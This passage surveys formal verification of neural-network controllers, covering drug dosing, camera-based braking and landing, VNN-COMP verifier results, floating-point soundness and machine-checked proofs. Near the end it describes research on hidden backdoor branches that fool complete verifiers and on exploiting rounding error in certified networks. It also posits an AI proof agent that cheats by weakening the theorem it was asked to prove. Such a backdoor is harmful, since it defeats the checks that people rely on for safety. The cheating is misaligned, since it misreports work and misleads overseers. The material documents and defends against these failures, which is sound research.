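The theorem also has a gap for patients who already have vancomycin in their blood. The starting concentration influences the first dose, but the formula for the total counts only drug from doses given since then. Suppose a patient starts at 30 and half of this remains when the second dose is due. The formula leaves out the remaining 15 units and could permit a dose that peaks near 30. A network that reads the measured concentration would account for the 15 units. The proof could cover this case with an extra term for the original drug, provided the body has already absorbed it.

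Vehicle does not check units. Sirman and colleagues give concentrations in millimoles per litre, but 30 mmol/L of vancomycin would be more than 40 grams per litre, so they probably mean milligrams per litre. The specification also defines both clinical and normalised inputs as lists of five real numbers, so Vehicle's compiler would not report an error if a developer left out the normalising step.

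### The verdict and the network file

Rocq cannot detect an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation. If the exported axiom is false, the final theorem may be false too, even though Rocq has checked every other step. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and verification are correct. They did not do the same for the translation to proof assistants. The 2026 paper gives only a short written proof for that translation, which assumes that the compiler's main components are correct.

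Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) built a checker, which they verified in Imandra, for the proofs that Marabou produces to support its verdicts. These proofs rely on Farkas' lemma, by which any set of linear inequalities with no solution has a weighted sum that gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Checking the sum is much easier than finding it. Sirman and colleagues hope to have Vehicle pass such proofs to the proof assistant in place of axioms.

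The hashes show whether the network file has changed since verification. They offer less protection during verification, because Marabou may load the file several times. According to *Verifying a specification*, a page from an older edition of Vehicle's manual, Vehicle does not detect changes made while the command is running. The export to Isabelle does not use the stored result, so users have to make sure the exported statement is up to date.

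A matching file also does not guarantee that the device computes the same outputs as the network in the proof, because Vehicle treats a network's numbers as exact real numbers and a device rounds them.

### Other drugs and other properties

Sirman and colleagues say that the method works for any drug that patients take by mouth, because switching drugs changes only the constants. They expect it to extend to many other systems in which the effect of each action rises to a single peak. The method's main restriction is that the network's part of the argument must be linear, and some systems may have no linear condition that is strong enough.

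The verified property protects patients only from too much vancomycin. A controller that never gives the drug satisfies it but leaves the infection untreated. A guarantee against underdosing would need a lower limit on the drug's concentration and a separate proof that the doses keep the concentration above that limit.

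## Controllers that act on camera images

The vancomycin network reads five measured numbers, but many controllers for cars and aircraft read a camera image. In most of the proofs so far, the network's action was a function of the state, a = f(s). With a camera it becomes

a = f(h(s, e))

where h is the camera and e stands for everything besides the state that affects the image, such as sunlight, rain and tyre marks. Nobody has equations for h in the real world, so someone has to supply an assertion about which images can occur in each state.

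### Why pixels make poor assertions

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s. Software reduces each image from a camera on the wing to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ from these 128 numbers, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle.

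A useful assertion would be "if the image shows the runway from two metres left of centre, the estimate of p is close to two metres left". Before a verifier can check this, the condition must be written as inequalities over 128 pixel values, and nobody knows how to do that. With 256 grey levels there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and nearly all of them are noise that no camera would produce.

Proofs of local robustness use a box around one photograph, which is easy to write but poorly describes the images the camera can produce. Suppose the box lets every pixel change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When the aircraft rolls forward a few metres, the dashes of the centreline move in the image, and some pixels change from light to dark. The new photograph is far outside the box, although p and θ are the same. A box large enough for both photographs would let these pixels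 vary independently, so it would also contain many images of broken or smeared dashes for which the network's output might be wrong.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, which account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a dash is in view. Its output feeds into the controller, so the two form one network with four inputs. The assertion about images is again a box, but in four dimensions instead of 128.

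The training data were 10,000 flight simulator images, all from the same 200 m of one runway. To keep verification tractable, the researchers trained a smaller generator, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, to imitate the first generator. They divided the states into 128 × 128 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell for all permitted latent values, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next.

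Katz and colleagues proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial heading error is at most 10 degrees, the reachable cells shrink within 16 seconds to a set near the centreline. This set is an inductive invariant, meaning that the aircraft never leaves it once inside, so the result holds for unlimited time.

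The range of the latent variables is also an assertion, and the researchers revised it after their first results. The values ran from −1 to 1 in training, but the generator often produced images with artefacts when the values were near either end. The proof therefore covers only values from −0.8 to 0.8. Nobody can say which runway conditions this excludes, because the variables have no defined physical meaning.

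Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the approach to a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 100 × 100 cells. When they analysed one control step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even the one with the greatest distance and a speed below 0.3 m/s. A car in that cell moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but the method rounds its position up to whole cells 60 cm wide. Under this analysis, the car could therefore be in the next cell after one step and could have hit the obstacle after about a hundred.

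Joining three steps into one large network reduced the rounding, and Cai and colleagues then proved 2,669 cells safe. In simulations, 3,463 other cells led to crashes, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. When the controller acted 10 times a second instead of 20, only 7.4% of the cells were undecided, but the number of cells with crashes rose by 1.7%.

### Cameras as geometry

In a simple scene, the assertion can come from geometry. The standard idealised model is the pinhole camera, which maps a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead to the position fX/Z on the sensor, where f is now the focal length of the lens. With a 50 mm lens, a runway edge 20 m to the side and 1,000 m ahead appears 1 mm from the centre of the sensor.

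In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) use this model for a network that lands an aircraft. Their scene consists of the two edges of a runway, and every pixel is 0 or 1. They rewrite the camera as a ReLU network whose weights they set by hand. They first describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, because ReLU networks cannot divide exactly. In these coordinates, the rest of the camera is piecewise linear. A verifier can then check, for each region of states, that the camera and controller together produce only actions the aircraft's equations allow.

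This model contains no clouds, shadows or other aircraft. Hand-written formulas can also contain mistakes. For example, the test for whether a point is in the frame, as printed, requires only its horizontal or its vertical coordinate to be within the limits, but both must be.

Researchers have built geometric models for other scenes too. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, treat a traffic sign as flat and study whether a network still recognises it when the camera's position and angle are uncertain. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds all the images that a moving camera can take of a scene made of Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged blobs of colour. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) instead computes a certified estimate of a target's position and orientation from a black-and-white image. The certificate assumes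 that noise never switches off pixels along the target's edges.

### Contracts on the estimation error

A third approach leaves images out of the proof. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle and a simple rule decides when to brake. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If the estimate is never more than 0.5 m too high, the car can stop in time by braking as soon as the estimate falls to 10.5 m plus the distance the car covers between two images. The assertion "the estimate is at most 0.5 m too high" is a perception contract. Because it involves only the state and the estimate, a proof about the plant can use it directly.

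According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built such contracts from data and used them to prove that a car stays in its lane. The proof is rigorous, but it assumes that the perception system satisfies the contract, which they can check only on recorded data. The paper also proposes estimating uncertainty while the system runs and choosing the action that suits the riskiest state the vehicle might be in.

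Conformal prediction attaches a probability to the bound. An engineer runs the system N times, records the largest estimation error in each run and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, so with 99 runs and α = 0.05 it is the 95th smallest. The error in a new run stays within this bound with at least 95% probability if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the joint probability of the 100 runs does not depend on their order.

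If large errors occur only in some states, for example because images blur at high speed, a single error bound for the whole run is looser than necessary in the others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the states into regions, each with its own bound, and uses these bounds in a reachability analysis. The resulting sets contain the state at every step with probability at least 1 − α.

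This probability applies to a run from a randomly drawn starting state. If all the failures come from one corner of the starting set, a vehicle that always starts there could fail every time. The recorded runs also depend on the controller, so engineers who retrain it need to record new runs.

### A stochastic world model

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) return to the braking problem with a world model, a network that learns to generate what a sensor would observe. Its latent variables have a physical meaning. In the colour version, the only latent variable, z, is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees.

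The model first turns the state into 32 maps of 4 × 4 values. Three further stages each double the resolution, which gives an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The sun's altitude enters only near the end, where the model rescales and shifts every value m in a map:

(1 + γ(z)) · m + β(z)

Here γ and β are linear functions of z, plus constants, that the model learns separately for each map. This design is meant to let the state determine the geometry of the scene and the sun only its appearance. The product γ(z) · m needs its own bounds. If two quantities x and y lie between 0 and 1, for example, then

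max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ xy ≤ min(x, y)

and each side consists of linear pieces that a verifier can use.

Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames from 240 drives in the driving simulator CARLA, with the sun fixed during each drive. They used 150 drives for training, 40 for validation and 50 for testing. Training minimises pixel differences plus a penalty for lost image structure. The model has 28,591 parameters and takes about 30 seconds to train on one H100 graphics processor.

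The verification uses no probabilities, although the title describes the model as stochastic. The property has to hold for every altitude of the sun, even if the altitude changes arbitrarily from one step to the next.

The plant updates the distance d and speed v every 0.05 s:

d′ = d − 0.05v

v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

One network uses the camera image to estimate the distance d. A second network, with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, computes the brake command u, between 0 and 1, from this estimate and the exact speed. The car must stop before d reaches zero.

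The starting set is the same grid of 10,000 cells. For each cell, the procedure applies the following steps until one settles it:

1. Simulate 5,000 random starts. If one crashes, the cell counts as falsified.
2. Enclose the reachable states step by step until the car has certainly stopped.
3. Tighten the bounds and split the cell into up to 6 × 6 pieces (12 × 12 for three difficult cells).
4. Analyse several steps together, as Cai and colleagues did.
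5. Work backwards from the crash, and show that the states reached by some step cannot lead to it in the remaining time.

In the cell with distances from 12.0 to 12.6 m and speeds from 9.0 to 9.3 m/s, full braking stops the car in under 6 m, and without braking it stops in 16 to 17 m, so the outcome depends on the network. A proof for this cell would cover every starting state in it and every sequence of sun altitudes.

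| Surrogate | Verification by | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, 430,000 parameters | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, 430,000 parameters | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, 29,000 parameters | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure settled every cell of the grey version, but about 1,030 of the 1,043 hours were spent on cells that Cai and colleagues had left open. In the colour version, 1,822 of the unresolved cells have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Backward analysis settled 4,216 of the 4,677 verified colour cells, and joining several steps settled none.

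These counts look more impressive than they are because of the plant's dynamics. The model car slows at 2.53 m/s² even without braking, so it would stop in time from about 38% of the starting set if the network never braked. From another 32% or so, even full braking comes too late. The network's response to the image affects whether the car stops in time only for the remaining 30%.

The colour result also depends on a simpler distance estimator than the benchmark's original, which uses attention and has 1.73 million parameters. An attention-based estimator of that size had an average error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for a convolutional one with 98,000 parameters. Within about 10 GPU-hours, however, the procedure verified 120 cells with the smaller estimator and only 10 with the larger one.

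### From the surrogate to the camera

For each verified cell, the theorem is that the car stops in time if the plant equations hold and every image comes from the world model. This also assumes that rounding errors in the bounding software do not invalidate the result, which Akinwande and colleagues do not claim to have proved.

Extending the theorem to a camera h would also require that, for every state s the car can reach and every condition e, there is a permitted z for which the controller reacts to the generated image g(s, z) exactly as it reacts to the camera's image h(s, e). Every run with the camera would then also be a run with the surrogate. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the camera and the surrogate, and measure their similarity instead.

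On 2,487 frames from the 50 test drives, the colour model's pixels had a root-mean-square error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the older GAN. The comparison is biased towards the colour model, because it received each frame's true sun altitude while the GAN's latent variables stayed at their middle values. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images, so the GAN may also have been trained on different scenes.

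A controller can act differently on two images with similar pixels. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a world model without latent variables for a car that has to climb a hill, in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. When they added a training penalty for predicted images that changed the controller's action, the average action error fell from 0.248 to 0.018, although the pixel error rose slightly. The gap between runs simulated with the world model and runs simulated with the original camera images fell from 3.05% to 0.07% of the state range.

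Geng and colleagues leave latent variables out of their image model because arbitrary noise inputs make the verifier check images that never occur. On a pole-balancing task, their bounds on the safety margin were 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But the tighter proof covers fewer conditions, because such a model produces only one image per state and so ignores changes in the surroundings, as Akinwande and colleagues object.

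Tests can only put an upper bound on how often the premise fails. Suppose the surrogate matched the controller's action on all 2,487 test frames. If the frames were independent, one could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.12% of frames in similar drives would be mismatched, which at 20 frames per second still allows an average of one mismatch every 42 seconds. The evidence is weaker than this because the frames come from only 50 drives. Fifty drives without a mismatch would still allow mismatches in almost 6% of drives.

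An engineer could narrow the gap by combining the approaches. If the distance estimates from real and generated images differ by at most ε, the verifier can widen every estimate by ε in both directions, so that the proof also covers real camera images. The bound ε is a perception contract, so it still has to come from data. Akinwande and colleagues do not include this margin.

The table separates what each approach proves from what it has to take from measurements.

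| Approach | Theorem | Premise that rests on measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Generator or world model | The loop is safe for every image the surrogate can produce | The controller reacts to camera images as it does to some generated image |
| Geometric model | The loop is safe for every image the formulas produce | The scene and the camera match the formulas |
| Perception contract | The loop is safe while the error stays within the bound | The error stays within the bound |
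| Conformal bound | The loop is safe with probability at least 1 − α if runs are exchangeable | Future runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones |

### New weather, new lens

A change of weather can make any of these premises false, even though the theorem remains valid. The colour world model varies only the sun's altitude, so its proofs do not cover fog, rain or night. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. A conformal bound computed from runs on dry days is not guaranteed to hold in rain, because rainy runs are not exchangeable with dry ones. Perception contracts can include the conditions under which they hold. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes an algorithm that looks for such conditions for a landing aircraft and for a drone that flies through gates. The algorithm can also find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low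 sun.

How much work a new lens requires depends on the approach. In the geometric model, the focal length is a constant in the formulas, so engineers can insert the new value and run the verifier again. In the example, replacing a 50 mm lens with a 35 mm one moves the runway edge from 1 mm to 0.7 mm. A generator has to be retrained on new images, which takes seconds for the small world model, and verification then takes hundreds of GPU-hours. With a contract, engineers have to measure the estimation error again. If it stays within the old bound, the proof about the plant still applies.

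## Proofs for networks with millions of parameters

In the braking-car study, a distance estimator with 1.73 million parameters slowed verification sharply. Yet verifiers have proved properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The best evidence of what verifiers can do with networks this large comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for open-loop verifiers.

Kaulen and colleagues report on the 2025 competition, which ranked seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits within a benchmark must total no more than six hours. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it. Each team chooses one of three equally priced cloud machines, one with 64 virtual processors and two with fewer processors and a graphics card each.

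A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for no answer, and −150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's score on average only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,567 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances, and all 124 that it missed concern image classifiers.

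The 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, grew to 13 tools and 3,618 instances. Seven of the nine extended benchmarks from 2025, including VGG16, moved into the regular track. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck took the top two places, followed by PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, came ninth, ahead of four others. It looks for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and stops without an answer if neither settles the question. Its ranking suggests that many instances need no case splitting.

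### What the winner solved

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on selected 2025 benchmarks, ordered by the size of each benchmark's largest network. "Inputs" is the number of quantities that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property and input region | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | Lyapunov conditions on rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂ | 68 | 12 | 100% |
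| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | invariance over the whole bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ten properties, from a small box to the full range | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | robustness, every pixel value ± 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| CORA image networks | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | robustness around one image | 22 | 131 | 85% |
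| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | robustness around one image, radius 1 to 15 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | robustness around one image | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | robustness around one image | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | output limit over the square [−2, 2]² | 15 | 17 | 100% |
| Generated road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | estimated distance close to the true one, small ranges | 9 | 12 | 100% |
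| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | robustness, from one changed pixel to all of them | 17 | 1 | 100% |

A high share solved does not mean that the networks are safe. On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 43 counterexamples and proved nothing.

The shares also depend on how the proposers chose the instances. They removed images that simple bounds could prove from both the vision transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, and for the vision transformers they also removed images where an attack found a counterexample. The 62.5% and 64.5% are therefore shares of the harder images that remained, and α,β-CROWN would do better on randomly chosen images.

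### Why size alone does not decide difficulty

PyRAT proved 13 of the 18 VGG16 properties. On a benchmark of networks with at most 35,000 parameters and a single hidden layer, it proved only 9 of the 50 true properties. These small networks encode 3SAT formulas, as in the proof that verification is NP-complete, and each input can take any value from 0 to 1.

One reason for such reversals is the number of neurons that can switch within the input region. A neuron in the first layer computes z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. If every input may move by ε, then z may move by

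ε · Σ |wᵢ|

in either direction, and the neuron can switch only if z is closer to zero than that. Take a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and weights with an average size of 0.02. With ε = 1/255, z can move by about 0.24. If only one of the 3,072 values changes, z moves by about 0.00008, and almost no neuron is that close to zero. A neuron that cannot switch is exactly linear in the region and causes no error in linear bounds. With one changed pixel, VGG16 is therefore close to a linear function, however many parameters it has.

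Rewriting a network can undo this advantage. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between 1 and 3, so that the neuron simply passes z on. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

has the same value, but both of its neurons can switch. Linear bounds now locate the result only to within 0.5. Relusplitter rewrites networks in this spirit. On the 2025 benchmark built with it, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the instances and nnenum 10.9%, although both had solved every instance of the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark. The comparison is rough, because the Relusplitter benchmark also includes networks from three other sources.

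Depth adds to the difficulty because each layer's bounds are computed from those of the layer before. If every layer doubled the width of the bounds relative to the true range, they would be 32 times too wide after five layers and 65,536 times too wide after sixteen. Small regions help here too, because narrow starting bounds leave most neurons in the later layers fixed on one side of zero.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input region directly, as it can for ACAS Xu. This is why three tools could solve all the instances with generated road images. In those instances, a network of up to 68 million parameters generates and processes the image, but only five input values vary. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their 67 million weights are zero.

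Activation functions also matter. The vision transformers are among the smaller networks in the table, but their attention layers stay nonlinear even when every ReLU is fixed as on or off.

### One image and the whole input range

A robustness proof for an image covers a very small region. If each of 3,072 values may move by 1/255 in either direction, this region fills about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of all images. By comparison, property φ₃ of ACAS Xu, which itself concerns a narrow situation, covers one forty-millionth of its network's input range. Proofs around 100 photographs of traffic signs guarantee nothing about the next photograph, and a moving camera takes many new ones each second.

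A controller needs a guarantee for every state it can meet. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues' largest network with such a guarantee, or a complete list of its failures, had 270 ReLUs. VNN-COMP keeps no record for properties over a whole input range, but several results show how far this kind of proof has come:

- Property φ₇ of ACAS Xu, on which Reluplex ran out of time, covers the full range of a network with 300 ReLUs. In 2025 three tools settled every ACAS Xu instance, including this one, in under two minutes each.
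- In the cersyve benchmark, one network contains the controller, the plant and a learned safety certificate. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances over the whole bounded state space, for systems with up to six state variables.
- Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled every cell of the braking problem with a surrogate camera of 430,000 parameters.

The braking result is the largest of these for a trained network in a control loop, and only distance, speed and a few latent variables vary in it. Between 2024 and 2026, the feasible network size for whole-range proofs thus rose from hundreds of neurons to hundreds of thousands of parameters, provided there are few inputs. The VCAS analysis also did more per network than the competition requires, since it used polynomial conditions and listed every region with a counterexample.

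The competition is moving towards such conditions. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version of its specification language allows nonlinear arithmetic and properties that relate several networks. The 2026 extended track includes 50 instances of a nonlinear cruise-control problem.

### Training for provability and its cost

Shi and colleagues' method for stability proofs is an example of certified training, which trains a network on guaranteed bounds. The simplest version for images is interval bound propagation, which passes a box around each training image through the network to get an interval for each class score. The loss then uses the lower end of the correct class's interval and the upper ends of the others.

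Suppose the correct class scores between 2.0 and 4.0 over the box, and its closest rival between 1.0 and 2.5. At the photograph itself, the scores might be 3.0 and 1.8, so ordinary training would change the weights fairly little. The worst-case margin is 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, and certified training keeps adjusting the weights until this margin is positive. The same quick calculation then proves robustness without branch and bound.

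Training with this method lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). Their network classified about half of the unperturbed test images correctly, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks. It was provably robust to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value on about a third of the test images.

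Part of this loss is unavoidable. Two classes might differ only by a faint texture, 0.01 in each of 100 pixels. A neuron's sum over these pixels would differ by 1 between the classes, but changes of 8/255 per pixel can shift that sum by 3.1. A robust network therefore has to ignore the texture, even though the texture would identify every clean image. The rest of the loss occurs because interval bounds are loose, so training also suppresses robust functions that the bounds cannot prove robust.

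A common compromise is to add a small amount of certified training. One of the two vision transformers in the competition was trained mainly on adversarial examples, with a weight of 0.01 on the interval loss. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is 62.21%, compared with 59.78% for the other, which was trained without the interval loss. The two also differ in depth, patch size and training perturbations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the interval loss.

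The trade-off can be quite different for controllers with few inputs. Shi and colleagues' certified training enlarged the regions where they could prove stability and made verification faster.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer runs it with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a short example:

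2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact result of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1, and 64-bit arithmetic also gives 1. 32-bit arithmetic gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs more digits than the format has and rounds back to 2²⁴. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting 2²⁴ from itself before adding 1 gives the right answer in both formats.

Suppose a steering network contains a branch that computes 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) and adds it to the command. In real arithmetic the branch equals 0, so a proof can ignore it. On a device that uses 32-bit floating point and works from left to right inside the brackets, the branch adds 1 to every command.

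Zombori and co-authors used this kind of effect deliberately in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They built networks with a hidden branch that a complete verifier misjudged, and showed how an attacker could add such a branch to an ordinary network as a backdoor. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too. They found images that a complete verifier had certified as robust, and permitted changes to those images that made the running network misclassify them.

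Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually tiny, since 32-bit numbers carry about seven decimal digits, but they matter when the proven margin is just as small. If an output must stay below 1, an engineer can prove that it stays below 0.99, but the 0.01 margin protects the system only if someone has shown that the device's rounding error is smaller.

That bound depends on details that the network file leaves out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, the standard exchange format, does not specify the implementation closely enough. Some researchers therefore verify the program that runs the network, usually written in C. This accounts for the actual order and precision of the operations but loses much of the structure that makes network verifiers fast. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026)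 addresses the same problem for certificates that bound how fast a network's output can change.

### Wrong verdicts in the competition

In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP also had trouble with rounding, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly when replayed, and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The counts of incorrect answers below include missing counterexamples.

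| Tool | Correct answers, exact rule | Incorrect, exact rule | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox does not claim to be sound, so its errors are expected. Most of the other errors come from two benchmarks. One is SoundnessBench, whose 50 properties are all false but have counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. CORA claimed to have proved 18 of them, and NeuralSAT 12. Under the exact rule, both tools earned points for these false proofs. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team designed the benchmark.

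The other is CIFAR-100. Under the exact rule, NNV received points for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, but the benchmark has only 200 instances, so two contradictory answers both counted as correct on at least 19 of them. With the tolerance, NNV's score on this benchmark fell from the highest to zero. NNV's entry includes a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees and may explain the contradictions.

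A tolerance can admit a counterexample to a property that is true. Suppose a property requires an output below 1, and the true maximum is 0.99995. A proof of the property is correct, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ the input that produces the maximum counts as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe the compromise adopted for 2026. The organisers replay each counterexample in one fixed software environment, and its input must satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none, so contradictory answers can both earn points.

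The counts in the table are lower limits on the number of false proofs. Unless a benchmark's designers know the answer in advance, a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Several verifiers use the same bounding techniques, and SuperSimple uses the library that α,β-CROWN is built on, so one mistake could affect more than one tool.

### Proofs that another program can check

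Anyone can check a counterexample by running the input through the network, but a tool that reports a property as proved usually returns only that verdict. Proof-producing verifiers also record why each case is impossible, so that others can check the proof.

The earlier example used branch and bound to prove that y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is at most 1 for x between −2 and 3. The record of that proof contains the split at x = 1 and the reason y > 1 is impossible on each side. For x ≤ 1, it contains the line (x + 2)/3, which lies above the first neuron's output, and the multiplier ⅓. Adding one third of the inequality x ≤ 1 to the bound y ≤ (x + 2)/3 gives y ≤ 1. For x ≥ 1, the record contains the equation y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

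A checker confirms that the cases cover the whole range, that the line (x + 2)/3 lies above the neuron's output, and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, and it doesn't need the heuristics that found the split or the multiplier ⅓. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used Imandra to verify a checker for proofs of this type produced by Marabou. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs.

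The size of the record is an obstacle. Shi and colleagues' verifier visited 2.7 billion parts for the quadrotor with lidar, so at one kilobyte per part, the record would fill 2.7 terabytes. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 rules require them.

Checked proofs would also make it less important who or what wrote the verifier. Few people will read all the code that an AI coding assistant wrote for Vibecheck, for example, but a small verified checker could confirm each of the tool's results. These results would still assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, so a developer who runs the network on a device would also need a bound on the device's rounding errors.

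## The cost of writing assertions and proofs

Verifying ordinary software also requires assertions, and some projects have recorded how much work theirs took. The best known is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does what its specification says. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

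A person-year is one person's work for a year, but journalists sometimes mistake it for a calendar year. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* repeats a claim that seL4 took twenty years to prove, when the team worked in parallel and finished in about five.

Much of the work on seL4 went into about 150 invariants, such as the requirement that every pointer in a certain list leads to an object of the right type. A call into the kernel may temporarily break an invariant but has to restore it before returning. The researchers had to prove this for each call and each invariant.

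### Signal's cryptographic code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a far longer proof about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. AI agents wrote the proof during a four-week project. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines in Lean, a proof assistant with its own programming language. According to Tom's Hardware, about 1.2 million lines deal with the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million with the compiled program's individual instructions. The short description of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says "over three million" lines.

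These proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of what each instruction does on an AArch64 processor, the type found in most phones. According to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), researchers and several AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every statement. Agents later audited the proof and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. If "codebase" means the Lean text, that is about 65,000 lines.

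An agent that writes proofs could cheat by changing the theorem. If its task is to prove p + f(p) > 0 for every position p > 0 of the crude car, it might prove this only for p < ½. AlphaProof Code therefore accepts a proof only if Lean's small checking program confirms it against the specification people approved.

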